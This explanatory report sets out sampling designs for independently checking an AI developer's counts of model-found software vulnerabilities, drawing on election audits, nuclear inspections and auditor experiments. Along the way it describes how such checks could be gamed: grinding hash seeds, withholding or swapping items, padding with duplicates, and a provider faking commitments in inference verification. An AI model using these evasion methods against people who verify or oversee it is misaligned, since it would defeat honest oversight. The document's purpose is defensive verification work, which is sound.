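# Sampling designs for independently checking a developer's reports of dangerous AI capabilities

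## What developers report and what outsiders check

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer systems, and publish some of the results. In some of these tests, a model now searches software for vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit, and the company reports how many it found. The lists of vulnerabilities run to tens of thousands of items, and outsiders have checked only a fraction of them. Readers who want to know how dangerous the model is have to generalize from the checked items to the rest, and how far they can do so depends on how the checked items were chosen.

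Anthropic and OpenAI both run efforts of this kind, as Epoch AI notes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes running totals for its effort. In February 2026 its staff began using an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search open-source software for flaws. In April the company announced the model and Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use it to find and fix flaws in their own code. By 2 November 2026 the open-source search had produced 37,966 candidate findings, which the model reports before any person has checked them. Outside security firms had reviewed about one in six.

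### Anthropic's pipeline

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model searches for bugs. The researchers load a project and its source code into a container, a sealed-off computing environment with no internet connection. The model first ranks the project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each is to hold an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while a file that processes raw data from the internet may get a 5. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest-ranked files. Each copy reads the code, forms a hypothesis about a flaw and runs the software to test it. It either finds no bug or writes a report with steps for reproducing the problem and a demonstration attack.

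Each report then goes to another run of the model, which is asked to confirm that the bug is "real and interesting". The model thus does the first filtering of its own output, removing reports that are technically correct but trivial.

Candidates go onto a list for human triage, the sorting of reports by validity and urgency. The glossary of Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced before any triage. It does not specify whether the count includes reports that the second run rejected. The list is ordered by severity, a rating of a vulnerability's impact as critical, high, medium or low. At this stage only the model has rated the bugs, so human reviewers start with the ones it rates highest.

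Six outside security firms hired by Anthropic do most of the reviewing. A firm reproduces the issue, decides whether the bug is real, reassesses its severity and writes a report for the maintainer, the person or team responsible for the software. A candidate that a reviewer judges real becomes a confirmed finding. Anthropic (2026) explains on its public dashboard that confirmed findings include bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix, for instance because they are in code that attackers cannot normally reach.

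By 2 November Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,862 reports after outside review and another 3,225 without it, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports and patched 629 of the bugs. Anthropic calls all 5,087 "disclosed", but Coopersmith (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, that this means reported to maintainers, not made public. While maintainers work on a fix, the details of most findings stay secret, and the public sees only an entry in a ledger of hashes, or digital fingerprints.

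The table sets the November counts beside those that Anthropic (2026) published on 22 May.

| Date of count | Candidate findings | Reviewed by outside firms | Confirmed | Not reviewed by outside firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 23,019 | 1,900 | 1,726 | 21,119 |
| 2 November 2026 | 37,966 | 6,376 | 6,009 | 31,590 |

Reviewers confirmed 90.8% of the findings they had examined by May and 94.2% of those they had examined by November. The May figures cover only Mythos Preview, while the November figures add other Claude models. Even with this difference, the trend is clear: the number of unreviewed findings grew by over 10,000, although the number reviewed more than tripled.

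### Why human review is the bottleneck

Searching for flaws is cheap. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20,000 running the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and got several dozen findings. A skilled person then has to work through each finding. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update on the programme, lists the steps as reproducing the issue, reassessing its severity, checking whether a fix already exists and writing a detailed report.

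Software can do some of this work. Many of the bugs are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, and the tool AddressSanitizer detects these automatically. Anthropic sent 112 bugs found by an earlier model to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all of them turned out to be real. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to such tools. But a flaw in how a program checks permissions may not cause a crash, and somebody has to work out whether an attacker could use it. Whether a real bug matters also depends on how people install and run the software.

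The other constraint is maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. They had already received a large number of poor AI-generated reports before these better ones arrived. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches; a high- or critical-severity bug took two weeks to patch on average. The company still agrees on a pace with maintainers before it sends many findings to one project, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

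The gap between candidate vulnerabilities and human reviews widened quickly in the autumn. On 8 October, Anthropic reported in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had over 29,000 candidates, of which people had reviewed about 6,000, and described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate" them. Less than four weeks later, the dashboard showed nearly 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews. *OSS Scanner*, the service Anthropic launched on 8 October, sends the model's reports to enrolled projects without human review. No one is likely to check the whole list soon, so an outsider who wants to judge it will have to work from a sample.

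### Three claims that need different evidence

A published list of findings can support the claim that the model can do this kind of work at all, that most of the listed findings are real, or that the list is complete. Readers often confuse these claims, although good evidence for one may do little to support another.

A few solid examples are enough to establish that the model can find serious vulnerabilities, even if the developer picked them. One of Anthropic's is a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD that let a remote attacker crash the machine. OpenBSD's developers have since patched it, and Carlini and colleagues explain the flaw line by line, so a competent programmer can verify it against the old code. Outside Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Epoch AI counted around 2,500 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities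 that notable organisations published in July 2026, about five times the monthly record from before the model's announcement. That total includes vulnerabilities found by many tools and people, so it is weaker evidence about any one model than the individual bugs are.

Examples do not show how often the model succeeds. The run that found the OpenBSD bug cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs, and Carlini and colleagues note that nobody could have known in advance which one would succeed.

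Striking examples can't show that most of the list is real; that requires a checked subset that resembles the whole list, and in May the checked subset did not. The model had rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates, a little over a quarter, as high or critical, but candidates with those ratings made up roughly nine in ten of those that people had reviewed. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* relays a warning from Echo, a software supply chain company, that the 1,900 reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample, so the 90.8% may describe little more than the best candidates. Tom's Hardware had made a similar complaint about the launch in April. Its article *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that Anthropic had extrapolated its "thousands" of severe vulnerabilities from 198 manual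 reviews.

No sample drawn from the developer's list can show whether the list is complete. Even if reviewers examined all 37,966 candidates and found every one to be real, they would not know what the model had overlooked, or what it had found and the company had left out. Evidence of missing items has to come from another source, such as a separate search of the same software or the records of the model's runs. Carlini and colleagues did not claim completeness in April. They described the bugs in their article as a lower bound on what they and their partners would identify over the following months.

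The decision being made determines which of these claims matters. A regulator asking whether a model has a certain skill may need only the examples. Someone estimating how many usable flaws an attacker could obtain with the model needs to know what share of the listed flaws is real and how many flaws the list is missing.

### Reasons to overstate and reasons to understate

A developer can gain from making its model look more dangerous than it is, because danger attracts attention and customers will pay for a model that finds flaws nobody else could find. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggests that the alarming accounts companies volunteer about their own systems may be "the best advertising money can't buy". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and complained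 that Anthropic withheld details and asked the public to trust it. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity recalls wondering at the launch whether it was a marketing campaign, given how little evidence came with it. VulnCheck is a security vendor with its own commercial interests.

Anthropic's own material shows the sales motive. The May update that reported 23,019 findings also promoted Claude Security, a code-scanning tool for business customers. The sums involved have grown since then. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, put the company's valuation at about $2 trillion at its stock market debut in November.

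Developers face the opposite temptation, to keep the count of dangerous findings low, when a high count could hurt sales. A developer may have promised, or the law may require, that a model above a certain capability threshold gets stronger safeguards or stays off the market. In the spring, for example, Anthropic held Mythos-class models back from general release because, in its view, no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe a structural conflict of interest: developers compete on capability and speed while also judging whether their own systems are too risky to release, and safety teams come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early.

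None of this is evidence that Anthropic has inflated or trimmed its list. The two motives matter when designing a check because they would damage the list in different ways. An overstated list contains false, trivial or repeated items, and a well-drawn sample will turn up some of them. Repetition can happen without any intent to mislead. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reports to maintainers after discovering that many duplicated its other findings. An understated list is missing items that belong on it, so a sample drawn from it may show no problems.

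### Sampling terms in a ten-item example

A small example can introduce the statistical terms. Suppose a developer reports ten findings, numbered 1 to 10, and an outside checker can examine only five. Seven of the findings are real (1 to 6 and 8), but the checker does not know this.

The *sampling frame* is the complete, fixed list from which the checker draws, here the ten numbered findings. The checker cannot draw a finding that the developer left off the list. The frame is not fixed if the developer can add or delete items after learning which ones the checker drew.

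To draw a *random sample*, the checker writes the ten findings' numbers on slips of paper, mixes them in a hat and takes out five without looking. Chance alone decides which findings are selected, and each has a known probability of selection, here one half. All 252 possible groups of five are equally likely, which makes this a *simple* random sample. Other random designs give some items a better chance than others, which is legitimate as long as the checker knows every item's chance and none is zero.

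The *true-positive rate*, which statisticians call precision, is the share of reviewed findings that reviewers judge real. Suppose four of the five drawn findings are real, a rate of 80%. The checker wants the rate for all ten, which is 70%. The difference is due to chance in which findings were drawn.

A *confidence interval* expresses the effect of that luck as a range. Having seen four real findings and one false one, the checker knows that the list holds at least four real findings and at most nine. If it held only four, the draw must have caught all of them, which happens in just 6 of the 252 possible draws of five findings from the list of ten, or about 2% of the time. A common method for a 95% interval discards any total that would produce a result this high or higher, or this low or lower, less than 2.5% of the time. Here it discards four and leaves a range of five to nine real findings,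 or 50% to 90% of the list. The range is wide because the checker examined only five findings. The 95% means that if the checker repeated the draw many times and computed a range after each, at least 95% of the ranges would contain the true number.

Now the developer chooses the five instead. It has sorted the list with its surest findings first, and it sends over numbers 1 to 5. All of them are real, so the true-positive rate is 100%, and it would be 100% every time the developer repeated the exercise. Because the five weren't chosen at random, the method for computing a confidence interval doesn't apply. The checker has learned nothing about findings 6 to 10, of which only two are real.

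## Fixing the list of findings and drawing the sample independently

In the ten-item example, the developer spoiled the check by picking the five findings itself. It could have got the same result less visibly by deleting its weakest findings shortly before a random draw, or by asking for a replacement each time a weak finding was drawn. A sample supports conclusions about the rest of the list only if the developer fixes the list before anyone can know which items the checker will examine, and cannot change the list or the draw afterwards. The table lists the steps in order.

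| Step | Manipulation it blocks |
|---|---|
| 1. Define one finding and merge duplicates | Padding the list with copies of good findings |
| 2. Set a cut-off date | Closing the list at a flattering moment |
| 3. Freeze and number the list | Adding, dropping or reordering items later |
| 4. Publish a cryptographic commitment to the whole list | Quietly rewriting items after the draw |
| 5. Generate a public random seed | Predicting or steering the draw |
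| 6. Let the checker draw | Picking items by hand |
| 7. Forbid substitutions | Swapping a weak item for a stronger one |
| 8. Count withheld and withdrawn items as failures, or report results both ways | Hiding bad items by refusing to show them |

### Deciding what counts as one finding

One faulty line of code can crash a program in several ways, and when many copies of a model search the same project, each crash may become a separate report. Counting entries in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, the standard public register of software flaws, does not reliably give the number of flaws, because at least four findings on Anthropic's public dashboard each have two CVE numbers. A workable rule is to count two reports as one finding if a single change to the code would fix both. The rule should also specify whether bugs with no effect on security count.

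Duplicate entries bias estimates even when the sample is random. Suppose a model produces 50 distinct suspected flaws, of which 30 are real, a true-positive rate of 60%. If ten of the real ones each appear six times, the list has 100 entries, 80 of them real. Estimates from a random sample will then be about 80% for the true-positive rate and about 80 for the number of real flaws, when there are only 30.

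The developer should therefore merge duplicates before the draw. Some will remain, so the checker also needs a rule for them. One option is to search the whole list for copies of each drawn item and accept the item only if it has the lowest number among them. Each real flaw then counts once, however often it appears.

### Closing the list

Anthropic's total grew by nearly 15,000 candidates between May and November 2026. A developer that can choose the day such a list closes can wait until a run of easy, reliable findings has come in. The parties should agree on the closing day in advance and specify which date determines whether a finding is on the list. According to its change notes, Anthropic has switched its published dates from Pacific Time to UTC, which moved some of them by a day. It also replaced the date a finding entered its tracker with a date "discovered or logged", which can be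 earlier. Neither change is suspicious, but either could move a finding across a cut-off.

The developer then freezes the list as a single file, with rows numbered consecutively from 1. Every finding in the published total gets a row, including those that reviewers have already rejected. The developer may remove false findings before the freeze, but must then lower the published total to match. If a developer advertises 37,966 findings and freezes a list of 30,000, a sample from that list describes only those 30,000.

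### Committing to a list without revealing it

The frozen file describes flaws that nobody has fixed, so the developer can publish only a hash of it. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, and even the smallest change to the input gives a completely different one. Under the widely used hash function SHA-256, the word "hello" becomes a string that starts 2cf24dba, while "Hello" with a capital H becomes one that starts 185f8db3.

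A developer that has published a file's hash cannot later produce an altered file to fit it, because nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file either, except by guessing the contents and hashing each guess. Guessing would succeed against a very short entry, such as a project's name and a severity level. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number to each row before hashing it and keeps that number secret until it reveals the row.

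A single hash of the whole file would commit the developer to its contents, but nobody could verify the hash without seeing every row. Hashing each row separately lets the developer reveal only the rows that the checker draws. For 37,966 candidates, the numbered list of hashes would be about five megabytes as plain text. The developer should post this list somewhere it cannot edit, such as a public archive, so that outsiders can establish when it made the commitment.

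A commitment guarantees only that the checker examines what the developer had written down before the draw. It doesn't prove that the findings are real or distinct, because a developer can hash an invented vulnerability, or hash the same bug twice with a word changed and get two unrelated strings.

### Drawing only after the commitment

Computers draw samples with a pseudo-random number generator, a program that expands a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. In one common method, the program appends 1 to the seed, hashes the result, treats the hash as a large number and divides it by the number of findings on the list. The remainder plus one gives the list position of the first finding to check. The program then repeats this with 2, 3 and so on in place of 1, skipping any finding it has already picked. Anyone who has the seed can repeat the calculation and confirm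 the selection.

Because the seed determines which rows the checker draws, the developer has to freeze the list before learning the seed. Otherwise, it could work out which rows would be drawn and put the findings it was most sure of there.

If the seed is the hash of the list itself, the developer can influence the sample even though nobody can predict a hash. It can change a comma, hash the list again, look at the resulting sample and repeat until it gets one it wants. Suppose 10% of a long list is false and the checker will examine 50 items. About one draw in 194 contains no false findings (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005), so a laptop making ten attempts a second would need about 20 seconds on average to find one.

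*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) measures this attack in a different setting. A company runs a language model for a customer, who wants evidence that it used the advertised model and not a cheaper one. Under the paper's protocol, the company splits the computation into chunks and commits to all the values passed between them. A random selection made after the commitment then determines which chunks the company must prove correct. When the selection depended only on the company's own commitment, a cheating company could fabricate a value and try again, with each attempt taking 12.5 milliseconds on the small model GPT-2.

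Lim and Yong's remedy is to bring in outside randomness after the commitment, using either a fresh number from the auditor or the output of a public source chosen in advance. The company could still influence the sample if it can register many versions and pick one later, or start again under a new name after an unlucky draw. They therefore require exactly one accepted commitment per request, and a retry must not lead to a new draw. For a list of vulnerabilities, this means one frozen list and one seed per period. Their software separates committing from proving, but it does not include the registration service that would enforce the rule.

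A small sample can easily miss a false item even when the list is fixed before the sample is drawn. In the largest run, on a 70-billion-parameter model, the protocol always checked the first and last chunks and drew three of the other 161. If one of those 161 was false, the chance of drawing it was 1.9%, and raising that chance to 95% would take 160 independent audits.

### Items the checker never gets to see

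Once the draw is public, the developer hands over the full details of the selected findings, and the checker confirms that each matches its hash. Some findings will be hard to check, for example because they need rare hardware to reproduce, or because the developer says that it has withdrawn them or that they are too sensitive to share. Replacing these with the next findings in the sequence biases the sample towards clear, well-documented findings, because the difficult ones are likely to differ from the easy ones.

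Suppose the checker draws 100 findings and judges 80 real and 5 false, while the developer withholds the other 15. The share of real findings is 94% (80 of 85) if the checker leaves out the withheld ones, 80% if the checker counts them as false, and 95% if the checker counts them as real. To report this honestly, the checker should give the range from 80% to 95% and then add the uncertainty from sampling.

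Reporting both ends of the range lets readers use the one that fits the developer's incentives. Counting withheld items as failures removes the reward for withholding if the developer wants the model to look powerful. But if the developer wants the model to look harmless, the same rule rewards withholding, because each serious flaw the developer holds back lowers the estimate.

Financial auditing standards similarly provide for adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors do the same. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should be able to report "insufficient evidence" as a result in its own right, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information.

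### Public dice in election audits

American election officials already work in nearly this order. In a risk-limiting audit, they examine randomly chosen paper ballots and continue until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that a wrong outcome survives the audit. In *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, Radcliffe (2026) reports that Texas began its first such audit in November 2026 and that, by the state's count, 16 states already use the method.

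The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) requires each county to compile a ballot manifest independently of the voting system. The manifest lists the county's batches of paper ballots, with the number of cards in each batch and the container that holds it. On the tenth day after the election, the county sends the state the manifest and a hash of it. Most counties also send a file of how the machines read each ballot, with a hash of that file.

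The state creates the seed three days later, at a public meeting announced at least a week ahead. Randomly chosen members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die until they have at least 20 digits. The Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) describes an audit for which participants rolled 20 separate dice. State officials, not the county, then draw the ballots and publish the selection before midnight. A board nominated by the political parties checks the seals on the containers, finds the selected ballots and records the voters' marks, which the state compares with the machine's readings. Orange County, California, also publishes its seed, and its page *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* explains how observers can combine it with the manifest to reproduce the sample.

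Before drawing the sample, a county must show that its manifest lists as many ballot cards as the machines recorded, which would reveal a missing batch. Someone checking a vulnerability list could ask for a comparable count from the logs of the model's runs, but that check would be weaker because the developer keeps the logs as well as the list.

### Declared inventories in nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspectors have long had to work from a list written by the party they are checking. The International Atomic Energy Agency verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. At a plant that handles such material, the operator closes its books on an agreed date, takes an inventory and gives inspectors a list of each container and its declared contents. The inspectors compare the list with the accounts, count the containers, and weigh or measure a random selection. Seals help them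 detect whether anyone has opened a container between visits.

The operator knows the inspectors' methods and can choose where to cheat. Since the 1960s, game theorists have analysed such contests as inspection games, in which each side picks its best strategy knowing that the other will do the same. Suppose the operator falsifies one of ten containers and the inspectors have time to open five. Whatever method the inspectors use, the ten containers' probabilities of selection add up to five. If some are above 50%, others must be below it, and the operator will falsify one of those. The inspectors can guarantee a 50% chance of detection only by giving every container the same chance of selection.

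When some items matter more than others, giving the important ones a higher chance of selection works better than giving all items equal chances. Suppose there are two items and time to check one, and an undetected fraud is worth 2 to the operator on the first item and 1 on the second. With equal chances, the operator falsifies the first and expects to gain 1. If the inspectors check the first item two times in three, the expected gain falls to two thirds whichever item the operator falsifies. This supports checking critical findings more often than minor ones, provided that minor ones keep some chance of selection and the checker accounts for the unequal chances when calculating the results.

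In both examples, the inspectors can announce the probabilities without helping the operator, as long as the draw stays unpredictable until the list is closed. If a developer's reviewers always start with the most severe findings, everyone, including the developer, can know in advance which part of the list won't be examined.

### Why Anthropic's ledger cannot serve as the frame

Anthropic already publishes hash commitments, but only for part of the list. On 2 November its ledger had 7,349 entries, compared with 37,966 candidates. The company adds only findings that it has reported to maintainers or plans to report, so at least 30,000 candidates have no entry. The ledger is also not a random sample of the list, because outside reviewers give priority to the findings rated most severe. A sample from the ledger could show how reliable the company's reports to maintainers are, but it would reveal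 little about the other candidates.

The ledger makes it hard for a developer to improve the findings it contains after the fact. Each hash covers a document that gives the project, the code version, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings at the time and the fingerprint of a demonstration attack. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash. When the disclosure period ends, it normally publishes the document, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the ledger. If a security firm has since changed its severity rating, the public page shows the new rating beside the original.

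The ledger is less reliable for dating findings and for counting them. The "date committed" comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or first listed the hash, so only an outside copy of the ledger can establish when a commitment became binding. One finding can also have several entries, because when staff edit its details, it gets a new hash and a new entry, and they mark the old one "withdrawn". They use the same label for findings they have retracted and for duplicates of known issues. Until a finding becomes public, outsiders see only the label and cannot tell a harmless edit from a mistake.

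November's correction for duplicates and the removal of some withdrawn findings lowered three of Anthropic's totals: all reports to maintainers, reports sent without outside review, and reports to which maintainers had responded. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction. But if duplicates reached the reports, the much larger list of candidates, which the company counts before any triage, probably contains them too. Readers could not detect them from the published true-positive rate, because duplicates are counted as real findings.

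The security firm VulnCheck has twice tried to reconcile the ledger with Anthropic's other figures. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) found only 27 fixed findings there in June, although Anthropic had mentioned 88 published security advisories when it announced the dashboard. The ledger also lacked the one CVE number that Anthropic had given at the April launch, for a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but that number has since appeared on the dashboard.

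The second attempt followed an update in late August. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard's 421 patched findings with the 202 marked as fixed in the ledger. One part of the site listed 70 CVE numbers and another listed 82. The counts of GitHub advisories were 49 and 77. He also noted that the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones, and said this made him question the true-positive rate, then 91.4%.

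That last inference is weak because "withdrawn" includes entries that staff had only edited, and the number of fixed findings depends on how fast maintainers work. Some of the other gaps may be a matter of timing, since Anthropic generally waits after a patch before publishing the details. The mismatches don't show that any finding is false, but they do show that an outsider could not rebuild the published totals from the published rows, which is a basic requirement for a sampling frame. Anthropic could meet this requirement by publishing a hash for every candidate as soon as the model reports it and stating a reason for every later change of status.

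### Checking flaws that must stay secret

A random sample would consist mostly of candidate flaws that only the developer knows about. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers who could fix them, so a random sample of 100 candidates would include about 13 that had been reported. If the checker published the rest, attackers could exploit any that are real.

Waiting for the flaws to become public does not solve the problem. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of publishing details of critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and others after 45 days, or sooner if a patch comes out. These limits apply to reports sent from January 2027, and earlier reports have 90 days. The period starts only when the company notifies a maintainer, so a candidate that nobody has reported can stay secret indefinitely.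 Publication can also be late. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit without being published.

The practical solution is to let the checker see the drawn findings in confidence. Anthropic's six outside firms already handle unpatched flaws, so secrecy alone is not a reason to refuse. Brundage and colleagues describe arrangements that other industries use, such as working on the company's premises or on monitored devices, with legal liability for leaks. In mergers, a "clean team" may study a rival's confidential files on condition that its members stay out of related business decisions. Brundage and colleagues also want test environments in which the company cannot watch or influence what the auditors do. In a vulnerability check, this would keep the developer from coaching reviewers on doubtful cases.

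The public can still verify much of the process. The list of hashes, the seed and the selected numbers reveal nothing about the flaws, and the checker can publish a verdict for each number without naming the software, along with a hash of its detailed notes. As maintainers release patches, the developer reveals the sampled findings one by one, and outsiders can compare each with its original hash and the checker's verdict. Until then, they can verify how the items were chosen but have to trust the checker's judgement of them.

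Confirmed flaws also create a duty to tell maintainers. The parties should agree beforehand who will tell them and how quickly, because a random sample will include projects that the developer had not planned to contact yet.

### Who chooses and pays the checker

A well-drawn sample is of little use if the people judging the findings depend on the company they are checking. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to submit yearly pollution audits and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, which in most cases was too little to cover the required measurements.

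Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They assigned about half the plants at random to a new system and left the others under the old one. In the new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
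- A central fund paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within about ten days. Auditors knew the probability but had no warning of the visits.
- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

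The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at plants under the old system, to measure honesty in both groups. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, often only just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to file such a false report. Some firms worked in both groups at once and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement was not simply due to better firms joining the scheme. Plants under the new rules responded by cutting their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the researchers' own network, reports that the regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives neither auditors nor officials any say in the assignments.

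The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other, because repeat measurements do little if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to be rehired, and higher pay does little if nobody checks the work. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. In Gujarat, every plant wanted low readings, whereas an AI developer might prefer a high or a low count of findings.

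Still, Anthropic selects and pays the firms that judge its findings, which is the arrangement that failed there. That does not show that the firms skew their verdicts in the company's favor. A second firm could test them the way the engineering colleges tested the auditors, by re-examining a random fifth of the verdicts without telling the first firm which ones.

Recent proposals for AI auditing would change auditors' financial ties to the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues say that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they examine, that no single client should provide a material part of an auditing firm's revenue, and that payment must not depend on the result. They consider these rules insufficient because an auditor may still hope for future work from the client, and they call for progress by the end of 2026 on payment models that remove this financial dependence.

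Kalkar and colleagues set out such a model in November. Companies would pay into a mandatory fund, and a separately governed administrator would choose, assign and pay the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator who had a documented conflict of interest or lacked qualifications, but could not choose its own. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable verdict or for finding more failures, and an oversight body would review a random selection of their work.

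Most of these institutions do not exist yet. Kalkar and colleagues note that Illinois has passed a law requiring yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, while California has created an official status for evaluators without requiring anyone to hire them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to employees'. Kalkar and colleagues warn that these evaluators still work on the developer's terms, and that disputes over what they may publish have already begun. A developer that wanted a credible check before any of these laws takes effect could pay an outside body, such as a university, a flat fee to draw the sample and assign the sampled findings to reviewers at random.

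## What a simple random sample shows

Suppose a university draws a simple random sample of 300 findings from a frozen list of 37,966, the size of Anthropic's list on 2 November 2026. Its reviewers confirm 270 of the 300, or 90%. Nobody has looked at the other 37,666, so the reviewers know for certain only that the list holds between 270 and 37,936 real findings. Because the university chose the 300 at random, they can also give a much narrower range of about 32,700 to 35,300, with 95% confidence.

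### Why chance is enough

Each finding is real or false before the draw, and the draw only determines which ones the reviewers see. In a simple random sample, every possible group of 300 is equally likely, and in nearly all of these groups the share of real findings is close to the share on the whole list. This follows from counting the groups, so it holds whatever share of the list is real. If only 80% of the list were real, fewer than one group in 50,000 would contain 270 or more real findings. A checker who finds that 270 of the 300 are real can therefore rule out with great confidence that only 80% of the list is real, without assuming anything about the unchecked findings.

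On average, the sample rate also equals the rate for the whole list. Each finding has a 300 in 37,966 chance of selection, or about 1 in 127, so the sample will on average contain that fraction of both the real findings and the false ones. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) gives the general theorem: under simple random sampling, the average of the sample mean over all possible draws equals the population mean. The best single estimate for the list is 90% of 37,966, or about 34,169 real findings.

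Statisticians call this reasoning design-based inference, because the probabilities come from the design of the draw. *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (2025) traces its use in surveys to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. The main alternative, as *Propensity Score Propagation* (2026) describes it, treats the observed items as random realizations from a hypothetical larger population. For a list of vulnerabilities, that would require a theory of how the model makes mistakes, which may be concentrated in one kind of software or one week's run. The methods in Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) require no such theory, because their probabilities arise solely from "observing fixed entities in a random order".

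Large sums of money depend on this kind of inference in audits of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. Under CMS's *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation*, contractors review a random sample of claims and use it to estimate the overpayment on all the claims.

### The hypergeometric and binomial models

The calculations use these symbols:

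| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Findings on the frozen list | 37,966 |
| n | Findings drawn and checked | 300 |
| M | Real findings on the list | Unknown |
| X | Real findings in the sample, before the draw | Varies from draw to draw |
| x | Real findings in the sample, as observed | 270 |
| p | True-positive rate of the list, M/N | Unknown |
| p̂ | True-positive rate of the sample, x/n | 0.90 |
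| z | Number of standard errors allowed on each side | 1.96 for 95% confidence |

The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of each possible result when the checker draws without putting anything back. Bartroff, Lorden and Wang (2021), in *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes*, write it in this form:

P(X = x) = C(M, x) × C(N − M, n − x) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator is the number of samples with exactly x real findings and n − x false ones, and the denominator is the number of all possible samples. In the earlier list of ten findings, seven were real and the checker drew five. The chance of drawing exactly four real ones was C(7, 4) × C(3, 1) / C(10, 5) = 35 × 3 / 252, or 42%.

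With a long list, a simpler formula gives nearly the same answer. If the checker put each finding back before drawing the next, the chance of drawing a real one would be p every time, and X would follow the binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = C(n, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

For the list of ten, this gives 36% instead of 42%. The approximation is poor because each draw noticeably changes what is left in the hat. For the list of 37,966, each draw changes very little. If 34,169 findings are real and the first 299 drawn are all real, the chance that the next one is real falls only from 90.0% to 89.9%.

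### From 270 out of 300 to a range

As in the ten-item example, the checker gets a range by keeping every value of p that fits the observed result. The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), measures how far the sample rate typically falls from p. In about 95% of draws, the sample rate is within 1.96 standard errors of p. The Wilson interval contains every value of p for which the observed 90% is within 1.96 standard errors of p.

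At p = 86.1%, 1.96 standard errors come to 3.9 percentage points, so an observed rate of 90% only just fits. At p = 92.9%, they come to 2.9 points, and 90% again only just fits. These two values are the ends of the interval. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the engineering statistics handbook of the American standards institute, gives a formula that finds them directly:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

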